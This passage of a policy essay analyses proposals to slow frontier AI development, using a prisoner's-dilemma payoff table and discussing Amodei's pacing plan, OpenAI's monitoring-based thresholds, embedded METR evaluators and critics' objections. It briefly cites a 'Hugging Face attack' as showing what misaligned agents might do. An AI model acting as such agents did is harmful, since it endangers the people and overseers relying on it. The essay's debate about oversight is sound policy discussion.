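With the two-week pause, A does better by pausing, whatever B does. If B pauses, A gets 4 instead of 2, and if B continues, A gets 2 instead of 0. With the six-month pause, A does better by continuing. If B pauses, A gets 70 instead of 40, and if B continues, A gets 0 instead of −30. The same is true of B. Both firms therefore continue and get nothing, although each would have gained $40 billion if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

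The difference comes from assuming that customers rarely change suppliers over a two-week delay but may do so over six months, and that a firm keeps most of the benefit of fixing its own faults but shares the benefit of preventing a catastrophe. Both assumptions seem reasonable, though nobody has measured them. A firm that expected its customers to be loyal might pause for longer.

A general pause also has drawbacks that the table omits. Patients might wait longer for new medicines, and governments would have to check that every developer was complying. If a third firm in another country refused to join, both of the firms that paused could lose business to it. But the table also understates the benefit of a pause, because it includes only harm to the two firms, and a catastrophe would mostly harm other people.

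A penalty could change the result. If each firm had to pay more than $30 billion for continuing, both would prefer the long pause whatever the other did. The EU's largest fine for these models is normally 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, so only a company with revenue of at least $1 trillion would face a fine that large. An order to withdraw a model from the European market might hurt a company more than the fine.

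OpenAI's own argument for common rules resembles the table. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for shared safety standards. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company says that its September pause weakened its competitive position and that common standards would let developers be cautious without losing ground to rivals.

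### Should the industry slow down?

In his September essay, which links to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, Amodei argues that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons are that AI is increasingly helping to build its successors and that the Hugging Face attack showed what more capable misaligned agents might do. He proposes placing outside evaluators in every leading company, setting common standards and speed limits among democratic countries, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

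He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available then. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. His point about 2023 is fair for laboratory research, but governments could have used a pause then to prepare laws, as Taiwan did after SARS.

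In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into five principles for a law: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development. Anthropic has adopted a small version of the limits on self-improvement. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future models.

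OpenAI proposes limiting how far AI may surpass human abilities until developers can show that their safeguards are good enough. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. To compare models, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. A common scale would be closer to Pinatubo's alert levels than each company's private thresholds are. However, perplexity doesn't measure whether a model will obey, and developers would still have to agree to the limits.

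Trump rejected the slowdown because he sees AI as a contest, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from setting the rules. The accusation has some basis, since Amodei also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wants China to cooperate on safety while America keeps its lead, and Chinese officials have little reason to welcome that.

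Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but doubted that research would slow. He thought companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Withholding them would do little about accidents during training and testing, which is when the Hugging Face attack happened.

Other critics object to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it and was preparing to sell shares. The leading company has an interest in rules that stop others from catching up. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has also warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. These motives do not make Amodei's argument wrong, but they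 are a good reason not to let the companies write or enforce the limits alone. Amodei himself says nobody should rely on self-regulation as a complete solution.

Embedded evaluators are supposed to help people act in time on warnings about AI. Since mid-October, six METR researchers have worked inside Anthropic with access similar to that of employees, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. thezvi doubts that evaluators are getting everything the companies promised, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. Evaluators could make an agreement to slow down more credible by reporting cheating, but they have no authority to stop it.

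Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi replies that Amodei never explains how Anthropic would find out it was wrong, and wants him to say whether he would support a pause if every relevant country joined. His answer would show whether the main obstacle is verification and diplomacy, or a disagreement between them about how dangerous AI is, which even a perfectly enforceable treaty would not resolve.
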